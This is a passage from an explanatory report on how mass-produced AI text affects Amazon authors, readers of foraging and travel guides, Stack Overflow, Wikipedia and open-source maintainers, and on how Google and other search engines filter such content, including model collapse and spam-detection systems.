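Chakrabarty and colleagues have better evidence from the launch period, which gives old and new books the same amount of time to sell. Among novels with no detected AI text, launch revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. Because this comparison leaves out AI novels, their poor sales can't explain the fall. The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text arrived latest in that genre and remained least common there.

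This pattern suggests that AI novels are taking income from other authors, but it covers only eight genres, which differ in many other ways. Average revenue also rose in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading, before it fell. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the evidence observational.

Authors may lose sales because readers never see their books. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that a little-known author's novel might not appear among the "related" books on Amazon, because so many AI novels match the same search terms. The same displacement happens in search results. Books without AI text also had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar book without paying extra, which probably helps AI novels.

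### How both studies can be right

AI novels can benefit readers while reducing human authors' income. Suppose 100 people each buy one novel a month, all by human authors, and then 12 of them switch to AI novels they prefer. Those 12 are better off, and the other 88 lose nothing if they can still find what they want, but human authors sell 12% fewer books. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from more variety and lower prices, and consider the overall effect on welfare unclear.

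The finding that established authors keep publishing is also compatible with lower earnings. An author who earns less from each book might still release two a year, or write faster to make up the difference. Many people also write for reasons other than money, so they could keep publishing as much for years after the income has gone.

One conflict is harder to resolve. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the typical human-written book was used about as much in 2025 as before ChatGPT, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell. The losses may be limited to self-published genre fiction, which is a small part of the first study. Lower prices could also reduce revenue without reducing readership. The ratings may also be misleading. Fradkin, who works for Amazon but wasn't speaking for it, warns that online platforms keep changing how they ask for ratings, so the number of ratings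 per sale changes too.

The gain to readers from machine-written books is a weak argument for mass-produced web pages. Old ebooks stay on sale when a new one appears, and buyers can check its price, sample and ratings before choosing. But a web page that enters the top ten search results pushes another out, and searchers see little more than a title and a short extract before they click. Even Amazon's better-informed customers seem to have gained only a few percent, and that figure doesn't subtract the time they spent looking.

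### Guidebooks that could hurt someone

A bad guide to wild mushrooms could kill its reader. In 2023, 404 Media's *‘Life or Death’* reported that Amazon was selling what appeared to be AI-written foraging guides for beginners. The New York Mycological Society told people to buy only from known authors and foragers, according to Fortune (2023). The Takeout's *For The Love Of God, Don't Let AI Choose Your Mushrooms* says 404 Media's reporter tested passages with a detector called ZeroGPT, and that Amazon removed the books after she contacted the company. ExplorersWeb's *Mushroom Foragers Warned Against AI-Generated Guides* describes a separate test in which the Guardian sent four excerpts from two mushroom books to a detection company, which scored all four as 100% AI.

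Detectors can be wrong about short passages, but these results make it likely that at least some of the books were machine-written. It is much less certain that any of them has poisoned anyone. The best-known case is a British family who reportedly went to hospital after relying on a book called "Mushrooms UK: A Guide to Harvesting Safe and Edible Mushrooms". *Family poisoned after using AI-generated foraging book bought online* traces the story to a Reddit post. Bored Panda repeated it in *My Entire Family Was In Hospital* while still waiting for the poster to reply to its message. The story may be true, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

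Better-documented poisonings involve AI identification tools rather than books. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) reports that people became severely ill after AI tools misidentified mushrooms as edible. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that in November 2026, French poison specialists said they suspected the same cause behind a jump in cases. These cases show that people have been harmed by trusting AI about mushrooms, which makes the danger from books plausible, but they aren't evidence that a book has hurt anyone.

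The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because doctors treating a poisoned forager have little reason to find out who wrote the guidebook, and a few cases could easily go unnoticed. Like the careless publisher described earlier, a publisher who sells such a guide without an expert's review risks seriously injuring a reader for a modest income.

Travel had both the fastest growth in releases and the highest share of AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's data. In October 2026, TouringPlans' *Terrible AI-Generated Disney books on Amazon, Part 3* reported more AI-generated guides. TouringPlans competes with these guides because it sells a holiday-planning service, but its reviewers know the parks well. A family that relies on a bad guide probably loses some money and part of a holiday, far more than the few seconds usually lost to a bad web page.

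### Amazon's publishing rules

Since September 2023, authors have had to tell Amazon when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Publishers Weekly reported at the time that the rule applies even if the author heavily edits the text afterwards. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted work. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the current page and found the same wording in all of them. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

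Amazon doesn't show these declarations to customers. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied included a disclosure to readers about whether it contained AI text. If Amazon displayed the declarations, readers could avoid AI books more quickly, but dishonest publishers would have a stronger reason to lie.

Amazon also limits how many new titles an account can create. In September 2023 it set the limit at three a day to prevent abuse, although it hadn't yet "seen a spike in our publishing numbers", Publishers Weekly reported. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, writes that Amazon introduced a limit of ten titles in 2025 and replaced it with two titles per format per week on 21 September 2026. An author can now publish two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardback. Amazon's announcement didn't mention AI, but Holloway thinks AI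 books are clearly the reason.

The first limit allowed one account to publish 1,095 ebooks a year, and the current limit allows 104. The new limit will restrain the most extreme producers. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in one year under 21 pen names, and would need to halve that output if all the books came from one account. But the most prolific AI authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample released dozens of books a year, which the new limit still allows.

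The limit will do even less about people who publish only one or two AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel searched eight subject areas for books by 1,436 randomly chosen authors who had started since 2023, and found just 2,000. In a help page headed *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?*, Amazon also invites anyone who regularly creates many titles to ask for an exception.

Stricter enforcement can harm honest authors. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) claims that Amazon's automated checks close the accounts of many people who have broken no rules. When Amazon closes an author's account, it removes all their books from sale and sometimes keeps royalties it already owes them. Umstattd's guest, the consultant Lesley Hensell, describes scammers who publish a copy of someone's book, build up sales, and then accuse the real author of copyright infringement.

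Neither gives any figures, and Hensell's firm earns money by helping people recover their accounts, so it is impossible to tell how common these mistakes are. With so many books, even a very accurate check would catch some innocent people. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote a false positive rate of 0.04% for Pangram. If Amazon applied a detector with that rate to the roughly 1.45 million human-written ebooks released in 2025, it would wrongly flag about 580 of them. Closing an account over each one could cost hundreds of authors their income and spare readers only a little browsing, so Amazon should have a person check before it closes an account.

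## Whether mass AI content drives out original and volunteer work

Established authors on Amazon have kept publishing books even though AI-written ones seem to be taking some of their sales. People who write for the open web may be easier to discourage, because most earn little per reader and many are unpaid volunteers. If enough of them stop, there will be fewer good pages to find, however well search engines rank the rest.

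### From lost visits to lost pages

In the earlier example of the $200 tutorial, a content farm's rewrite takes so many visitors that the author has no financial reason to write another. If many authors stopped writing tutorials for this reason, searchers would find older or thinner advice, and companies that train language models on web text would have poorer material.

Volunteer sites can decline in a similar way without losing any income. Noroozian and colleagues warn that fewer visitors probably means fewer contributors. Suppose a site has 10,000 editors, and each year it gains 1,000 and loses a tenth, so the total stays the same. If a fifth of its visitors disappear and recruitment falls in proportion, the number of editors will eventually fall to 8,000. But it will still be 9,800 after one year and about 9,200 after five, so the harm could be well under way before anyone noticed.

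Chatbots and AI summaries also take visitors from original sites, with or without content farms. We need to know how much of a fall in visits or contributions comes from people getting their answers from these tools before we can treat it as evidence against content farms.

### Visits lost to AI summaries

Google now answers many searches itself with AI Overviews. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries chosen to represent real searches. The rate was 94.6% for complex questions from a Reddit forum and 17.4% for shopping keywords.

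*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) recorded clicks, which Grossman and colleagues didn't. Its panel of Google users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to those with one. Only 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on one of the Overview's sources. Overviews appeared on just 18% of searches in this study, perhaps because it counted every search people made, including repeated ones for familiar sites.

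The difference in clicks doesn't prove that Overviews caused it. Google may show them mostly for simple questions, which people can often answer from the short extracts in the results. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other sites. At least part of the difference is therefore causal. If all of it were, websites would lose this share of their clicks:

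lost share = share of searches with an Overview × (1 − 8/15)

The loss is 8% if Overviews appear on 18% of searches, and 24% if they appear on 51.5%. For factual questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made", Grossman and colleagues saw Overviews 86.2% of the time, which implies a loss of about 40%.

We can compare the visits that other sites lose to Overviews with those they lose to mass-produced pages. AI-dominant sites filled between 7.5% and 14% of the Bing results that He and Govindan collected for how-to questions. If those sites get clicks in proportion to their share of results, and Google shows as many of them as Bing does and produces Overviews for how-to questions as often as for factual ones, mass-produced pages would account for 16% to 26% of the visits that other how-to sites lose to mass-produced pages and Overviews combined. If Overviews caused only half of the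 difference in clicks, the range would be 27% to 41%.

These figures are rough and probably overstate the harm to original work. Many of the displaced pages had little substance themselves, and the calculation leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) argues that AI answers threaten a site's traffic less when only the site itself can meet the user's need. An AI answer can replace a page on removing duplicates in Excel, but not an online shop.

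### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers ask and answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, and anyone can read the results. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper argues that AI only sped up an existing decline, but its evidence is a round of layoffs in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

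Noroozian and colleagues describe a better test from 2024 by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people couldn't easily use ChatGPT. Content farms can explain very little of that drop. Only about 2% of new sites were AI-dominant in late 2022, so there were few to draw readers away by the following spring. A programmer who lands on a useless page also has more reason to ask a question on Stack Overflow.

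Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release. The ban may have protected the quality of the site, but it couldn't stop people from asking ChatGPT instead.

The causes of the later decline are harder to separate. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that the losses were mainly in easier subjects that already had many posts. Chatbots do well on those subjects, but content farms also prefer them, so either could explain the pattern.

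Some of the missing questions would have repeated old ones, so losing them did little harm. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research showing that newer users left while experienced ones stayed, and that the remaining questions are more complex and better documented. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but the next person with the problem can't find it by searching.

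We could easily blame AI for too much of the decline at a smaller sister site, Ethereum Stack Exchange, which serves developers who work with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to thirteen. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also reports that the share of accepted answers from the site's most highly rated users had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. The cryptocurrency market also slumped in 2022, and an earlier slump had cut the number of questions by 64%.

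### Wikipedia's extra work

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on newly created articles and flagged about 5% of those from August 2024. They had set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of older articles, and they treat their results as lower bounds. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and others to write for Wikipedia, found a similar share in its own programmes, where a detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*).

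Citations are the worst problem. A chatbot can produce true statements and real sources, but Sage Ross writes in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that matching the two "is where AI usually completely breaks down". A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* whose German and French sources existed but were off topic. The French one was about a different creature. A chatbot can write such a passage in seconds, but a volunteer has to open and read both sources to find out what is wrong.

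Wikipedia's editors have responded with stricter rules. In August 2025 they agreed to let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. One editor argued in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that "the ability to quickly generate a lot of bogus content is problematic" unless editors can delete it just as quickly. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned AI from writing or rewriting articles, except for translation and light corrections to an editor's own text. A high score from an AI detector still isn't enough to delete an article without discussion, so people have to do much of the checking themselves.

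The exception for translation also creates work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that the organisation OKA told its contractors to paste articles into popular chatbots, though it also instructed them in writing to check the results.

Supervision can reduce the problem. Wiki Education began warning its students about AI text in autumn 2025, and the share of their writing flagged as AI fell to just above 10%, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Its staff remove flagged text from articles and ask the student to show where the source supports each claim, but most of Wikipedia has no paid staff to do this.

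Strict rules can discourage good editors too. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes a false accusation of using AI and a "bruising" attempt to correct it, though this is only one person's account. Interviews with 16 editors in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) suggest that AI helps experienced editors explore new topics but interrupts how newcomers learn. If fewer newcomers become experienced editors, Wikipedia will have fewer people to check everyone else's work.

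There is little sign so far that AI text has driven volunteers away. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) found that editing of the English Wikipedia peaked around 2007. When ChatGPT appeared, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to edits to articles, but the long-term trends didn't change. Because the study used article edits as the comparison, it can't show whether article edits fell too, and its data ends in July 2025. The English Wikipedia reached its billionth edit only in 2021, so the paper's total of 18 billion edits looks wrong, and the direction of its results is more reliable than their size.

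Wikipedia has lost readers, but content farms are probably not the main reason. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* compares visits to the same articles in different languages, and estimates that Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to the English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month, or roughly 1% of Wikipedia's page views in all languages. In InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), co-founder Jimmy Wales calls an 8% fall in human traffic significant but not catastrophic, since the site is funded by donations rather than advertising.

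AI companies also add to Wikipedia's costs directly, through automated traffic that mass publishers play no part in. Noroozian and colleagues report that automated programs account for 65% of the most expensive traffic to Wikimedia's sites. Wales told AFP that "hammering us with millions of requests costs real money" (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, 2026).

Wikipedia's volunteers also have more promotional edits to deal with. Ross points out that advertising on Wikipedia used to take some skill, because promoters had to imitate its neutral tone, and now AI does that for them. Chatbots pick up new edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets. Like publishers who write pages for AI assistants to cite, these promoters want chatbots to repeat their material.

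### Submissions that someone has to read

Volunteers also have to check submissions to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Outsiders propose changes to the code in "pull requests", and the project's maintainers decide which to accept.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop and found 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those received 42% of the total. If each request took a maintainer fifteen minutes, July's would have taken 84 hours, a serious burden for a few projects but negligible for the rest.

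The true number is surely higher, because maintainers can close a bad request without marking it. Part of the increase may come from more maintainers adopting the label. The requests came from 1,074 people, at least half of whom sent only one. A maintainer can block a persistent spammer, but blocking doesn't help much against hundreds of people who each waste a few minutes.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the effect of AI-written submissions on open-source projects to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a server with requests. One maintainer described an AI-written report of a nonsensical problem, followed by an AI-written "fix" that deleted large blocks of code. According to Raskin and colleagues' summary of the paper's analysis of 294 projects, pull requests increased in 2025 and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance rates fell most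 for people who contributed only once, a group that may include some honest newcomers.

False security reports take up more time, because maintainers put other work aside to investigate them. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who wrote that made-up problems "effectively prevent us from doing real project work". When a project pays for reports, people have a reason to send many low-effort guesses, just as advertising gives publishers a reason to produce many cheap pages.

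Newer AI-generated bug reports are more useful. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (code meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.1% of others, so most of the AI-generated ones passed. A project that receives fifty genuine reports in a month still has a lot to do, but its users benefit from the work.

Volunteer moderators on social platforms also have to deal with AI-written posts, and Reeves and colleagues note that Reddit's moderators already do a lot of work that users don't see. Reddit and Medium ban earning money from AI-written posts, which removes one motive for mass posting, but people can still post in bulk to promote a product or to get AI assistants to mention it.

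### Model collapse

AI developers train their models on text from the web, so a flood of machine-written pages could harm them too. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each new model is trained on the previous one's output, later models produce less varied and eventually repetitive text. Researchers call this model collapse. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models produce rare material less often than it appears in their training data, so each generation of models loses more of it.

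Chance alone can have this effect. Suppose one page in a training set of 100 describes a rare plant disease. A model learns from the set and writes 100 new pages, each with a 1% chance of covering the disease. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them does, in which case a model trained only on those pages can't learn about the disease. If each new model trains only on the previous model's pages, the chance that the disease has disappeared is nearly three quarters after five rounds. The disease can't disappear if developers keep the original page in every training set.

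Other researchers gave essentially that reply. They showed that keeping the real data alongside the growing stock of model output can stop errors from increasing without limit, as *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) explains. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% of the real data changes this result. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, and the leading models have kept improving as AI text has spread.

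Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic text is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion can cause it. But *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare material, so a slightly worse model has collapsed under only some of them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines whether a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

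A model can also get worse at some things even when its average performance does not fall. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse* trained a small Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics problems. Its strong skills improved while its weak ones deteriorated. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that communities whose languages have little written text are in the most danger, because generated text can easily outnumber what their members have written.

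To teach a model about software released next year, AI developers need people to keep solving new problems and posting the answers publicly, which people now do much less often on Stack Overflow. Retaining old human text won't supply those answers. The loss of new human writing may therefore be a bigger problem for AI developers than the spread of AI text.

### How to separate the causes

The trial described earlier, which removes an AI page from some people's search results, would measure the harm to searchers but not the effect on authors. To measure that effect, a search company would have to change the results for whole subjects, because authors decide whether to keep writing based on months of traffic from everyone interested in their subject.

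Google could choose 400 narrow subjects and divide them at random into four equal groups. For a year or two, it would hide AI-dominant sites in one group, AI Overviews in another and both in a third, and change nothing in the fourth. Reviewers who didn't know the groups would then count the original work that people had published on each subject. If output rose only in the groups without Overviews, content farms would not be the main cause. The trial couldn't measure the effect of people asking chatbots directly, because they could do that in every group.

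Google may not want to hide Overviews for a year, but outside researchers could study the effects of its ranking updates. When Google demotes a batch of content farms, some original sites regain visitors, while others that never competed with the farms don't. If the sites that regain visitors start publishing more original work than the others, the content farms had probably been causing them to publish less.

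Open-source projects and Wikipedia could measure the burden on volunteers more directly by asking a random sample of them to record how long they spend on AI-written submissions. The volunteers should also record the time they spend on bad submissions from people, because they dealt with plenty of those before ChatGPT.

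## What search engines do about mass-produced pages

Search engines have far too many pages to check one at a time, as Wikipedia's volunteers do with suspect articles, so they rely mainly on automated filters. A bad page doesn't harm searchers if a filter keeps it out of the top results. The harm a publisher does therefore depends partly on how well the filters work.

### Google's rule

Until March 2024, Google's spam policy covered "automatically-generated content" only when its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced the broader rule on scaled content abuse. Google said that it often couldn't tell whether a machine alone had produced a poor page, and that the new rule applies whether machines, people or both made the pages.

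Google now judges mass-produced pages by why they were made and whether they help anyone. Its current policy gives several examples of abuse, including rewording or translating copied text without adding value, stitching together pieces of other people's pages, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. Causal's 1,800 articles, based on a competitor's list of pages, look like a clear case of abuse. A charity's carefully checked first-aid translations would be acceptable, because Google objects to translation only when it adds little value.

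Google also banned buying an expired domain name so that worthless pages can benefit from its old reputation. The ban fits Vujinović's example of the closed restaurant fairly well, but it doesn't fit a company that buys a working publication and fills it with AI text, as Brown Brothers Media did. In that case, Google has to judge whether the articles are any good.

### How Google enforces it

Google's automated systems can lower a page in search results or remove it. Sometimes an employee reviews the site instead and imposes a manual action, which can also remove pages and is the kind of penalty that Law thinks ended Causal's run. Google notifies the owner of a manual action, and the owner can ask Google to reconsider. An owner whose traffic falls after an automated change usually has to guess why.

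Google also employs people to rate samples of its results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2025) quotes their instructions, which say raters must grade mass-produced pages with nothing original "Lowest", even if they don't know whether AI wrote them. Using AI doesn't by itself lower a page's grade, and paraphrasing can be valuable, as when an expert explains a government policy in plain language. Google uses the grades to evaluate its ranking systems, not to rank individual pages.

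On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, its more conversational form of search. PPC Land (2026) points out that this added no new rules, but made clear that the policies apply to sites built to get cited in AI answers, such as Ray's "FAQ farms". Marketers had noticed a year earlier that a company could get AI Overviews to call it the best in its field by publishing a list with itself at the top. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) describes a BBC investigation that found misleading pages could also influence other companies' chatbots. In a new guide, Google (2026) advises site owners who want to appear in its AI answers to publish unique, "non-commodity" content.

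Effective enforcement can take years. PPC Land notes that Google first acted against unnatural links with manual penalties, released an automated system called Penguin in 2012, and fully deployed a newer system only in December 2022. In October 2026, Google's John Mueller said the company's systems would eventually catch low-effort tricks for ranking in AI search (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

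That may worry a company that wants to be in Google's results for decades, but a content farm can profit long before then. If a thousand two-cent articles get 20,000 visits a month and earn $2 per thousand visits, the owner recovers the $20 spent on them in about two weeks. If Google demotes the site after eight months, the owner will have earned $320, and searchers will have lost 444 hours at ten seconds a visit. If Google had acted within a week, searchers would have lost about 13 hours, and the owner would have lost money and had little reason to try again.

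### Whether the results have improved

In March 2024, Google predicted that its changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. The following month it put the reduction at 45%. Both figures came from Google's own unpublished evaluations and included improvements it had been making since 2022. Google didn't say how common this content was before the changes, so a 45% cut could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%.

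The independent audit described earlier found little change in the average quality of the websites Google showed, but it could have missed improvements in individual pages.

Google has released less information about its updates in 2026. It completed a spam update in March in under 20 hours and never disclosed what kind of spam the update targeted. Schwartz (2026) reports in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that Google completed its September spam update in October.

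Google's core updates are broader. It makes them several times a year and describes them as significant changes to its ranking systems as a whole. One began on 10 November 2026 and took two weeks. Google called it "a regular update" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out*).

Some search consultants think the update was more than that. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Panda, the 2011 update that demoted many content farms, and advises site owners to check which templated sections lost visibility. *Twas The Core Before Core* (Gabe, 2026) presents six case studies.

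These accounts may be accurate about who lost traffic, but they can't prove why. The first page has only ten places, so any update makes some sites lose traffic, and some of those sites will have templated pages. The ranking data may also be unreliable, since Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, suspects that the tools outsiders use to track rankings were struggling to follow the changes. Better evidence would be a random sample of sites, chosen before an update, in which mass-produced pages then fell further than other pages of similar age and popularity. According to Schwartz (2026), in *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, Google has already announced another core update for December, which could obscure the effects of this one.

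Google has been more specific about Discover, the feed where many of the French sites that Manach counted hope to earn their money. At an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, it told site owners that Discover now uses signals from Search that "precisely target AI slop". Users' complaints and other negative reactions then "decreased substantially", according to a slide reproduced in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* that Google also screens out content that is low-quality or breaks its policies.

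Google gave no figures. A drop in complaints is a good sign, since complaints come from the people the filter is meant to help, but users can complain only about slop they recognise. Complaints would also fall if the remaining articles had become more convincing.

### Looking for the operator

Google has published more detail about how it finds AI spam in video. Mathur, Liu and colleagues argue in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* that checking items one at a time no longer works. Older filters often look for copies of known spam, but a spammer using generative AI can make many versions that serve the same purpose without matching one another, and can keep adjusting them to stay just within the rules.

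The system they describe therefore looks for groups of accounts under common control. One part links accounts by technical traces and the timing of their activity. Another uses a language model to summarise each channel's videos, then checks for repeated story templates and uploads too frequent for a person to manage. When both parts strongly suggest spam, the system can close the accounts automatically. It sends unclear cases to human reviewers. Judging accounts in groups also takes less computing than examining every video individually.

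For AI-narrated stories, the classifier was right in 95% of the cases where it automatically decided that a channel broke the rules, and it caught 83% of the channels that broke them. For sexual material, it was just as often right but caught only 68%. Google deliberately accepts these misses to avoid punishing honest creators.

Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) write in an abstract of the same work that the system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months and halved the number of human reviews. The groups averaged only 2.6 channels each, so most groups must have been small.

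*SlopShape* takes the platform to be YouTube, but Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130k channels in six months* reports that Google hasn't confirmed this. YouTube has missed some large networks. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes one, a coordinated group of channels with AI-generated presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine.

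Search Engine Journal's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* raises only the possibility that Google uses this system for web pages. Google does say that its spam systems for Search look for "subtle patterns and connections" that can expose spam sites that seem legitimate.

That approach should work well against operators with many sites, such as the fewer than 300 operators who run most of the French sites. It is harder to use on the open web than on a video platform, because people need an account to upload a video but can publish a web page without telling Google who they are. It also does little about a plumber who adds AI articles to a single business site, since there is no network to find.

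### Other search engines

Smaller search engines have less data for finding networks, but they can ask their users for help. Kagi, a subscription search engine, started a reporting scheme called SlopStop in November 2025. If Kagi confirms that a site publishes mostly AI-generated material, it ranks the whole site lower in its results. Google also accepts reports from users, but mainly to improve its automated detection.

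Kagi judges pages by who or what wrote them, while Google judges them by their value. Authorship is often easier to determine than value, but a rule based on it could demote the charity's checked translations along with content farms' pages. Someone also has to check the reports, because a site's competitors have a reason to send false ones.

In February 2026, Google and Microsoft, which runs Bing, both warned publishers against making separate versions of their pages for AI programs to read. They regard this newer practice as a form of cloaking, which means showing search engines something different from what people see. He and Govindan's how-to searches showed that Bing's filters still let through many mass-produced pages in 2025.

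### What filtering costs

Filters can harm honest publishers by mistake. If 5% of the decisions to remove those 130,000 channels were wrong, Google wrongly removed 6,500. Mathur and colleagues report that Google overturned fewer than 1% of decisions, which would be under 1,300 channels. The true error rate may be below 5% because the system looks for a suspicious group as well as a suspicious channel, but it may be above 1% because some owners of wrongly removed channels probably never appealed. Outlook Respawn raises a particular concern about media companies that legitimately run several channels.

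Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which can be unfair to individual pages. A good article on a weak site starts at a disadvantage. The presumption helps careful publishers, but it also helps people who buy a respected site and fill it with low-quality pages.

Small publishers may lose from the changes to Discover too. A year earlier, Google had kept Discover's use of Search rankings to a minimum. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025), relying on its reporter's memory of a conversation with a Google employee, says this was because the Discover team wanted to promote smaller publishers that might not rank well in Search. Google's new signals may be precise enough to avoid harming small publishers, but the company hasn't published evidence of that.

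Checking pages can also cost more than writing them. Classifying a site with Pangram's commercial detector costs over a dollar, while a content farm can produce 15 pages for about 30 cents, according to He and Govindan. Google can surely run its own detectors for much less, but it still has to pay reviewers and develop new methods when spammers change theirs.

Mathur, Zhao and colleagues named *The Synthetic Gap* after the delay between a new kind of attack and the defence against it. They say human investigators can't keep up, and describe AI agents that do part of the work. An agent might notice, for example, that every channel in a group uses the same operating system version and uploads within the same five seconds. They say early results show faster investigations, but don't report how much faster or how often the agents are right.

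Google's power to demote sites has also led to a legal dispute. PPC Land reports that on 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest platforms can treat businesses that depend on them. The policy, which is separate from the rule on scaled content, covers pages that another company supplies to an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as payday-loan reviews on an educational site.

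Many publishers earn money from partnerships like these, and Google has to decide which ones are acceptable. It says it would probably leave alone a coupon section that a publisher helps to edit and clearly labels. It would probably act against an unsigned article promoting cannabis oil on a business publication's site if the article is unrelated to the rest of the site.

Google is now lifting manual actions under this policy for searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It may instead rank the outside company's pages separately from the rest of the site, so a casino page has to compete with other casino pages on its own merits. Google also promises site owners there quicker and fuller answers to appeals, and some can take disputes to mediation. Google doesn't say whether the investigation led to these changes.

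Ranking each page separately does less damage when Google is wrong, because a good page can still rank well on its own. Appeals also help honest site owners, but Google has to pay people to review them, and operators of worthless sites can appeal too.

### Whether filters excuse the publisher

Google tells owners of mass-produced content to exclude it from Search, which they can do with a short tag in each page's code. A publisher who doesn't mind if nobody finds the pages can easily add the tag. One who knows the pages are poor and leaves it out is hoping that Google's filter will fail. Google's responsibility for keeping bad pages out of its results doesn't excuse this, and a page isn't necessarily good enough because it got through. A publisher who thinks the pages are good has a better defence, but it depends on their quality, not on the filter.

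Filtering is also part of the cost that mass publishers impose. Rao and Reiley's estimate for email spam included technology as well as people's time. We can add a similar term to the earlier formula for web pages:

expected cost = *p* × *v* × *d* + *f*

Here *f* is the extra filtering cost that one page causes, including the losses to sites that Google demotes by mistake. Better filters reduce *p*, the chance that a page reaches the top results. But *f* doesn't depend on anyone seeing the page, so a publisher whose pages never rank can still impose a cost.

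For a single page, *f* is very small, because Google would need its filters anyway. It is larger for an operator who spreads pages over dozens of sites or keeps rewording them to avoid detection, because Google may have to develop a new defence.

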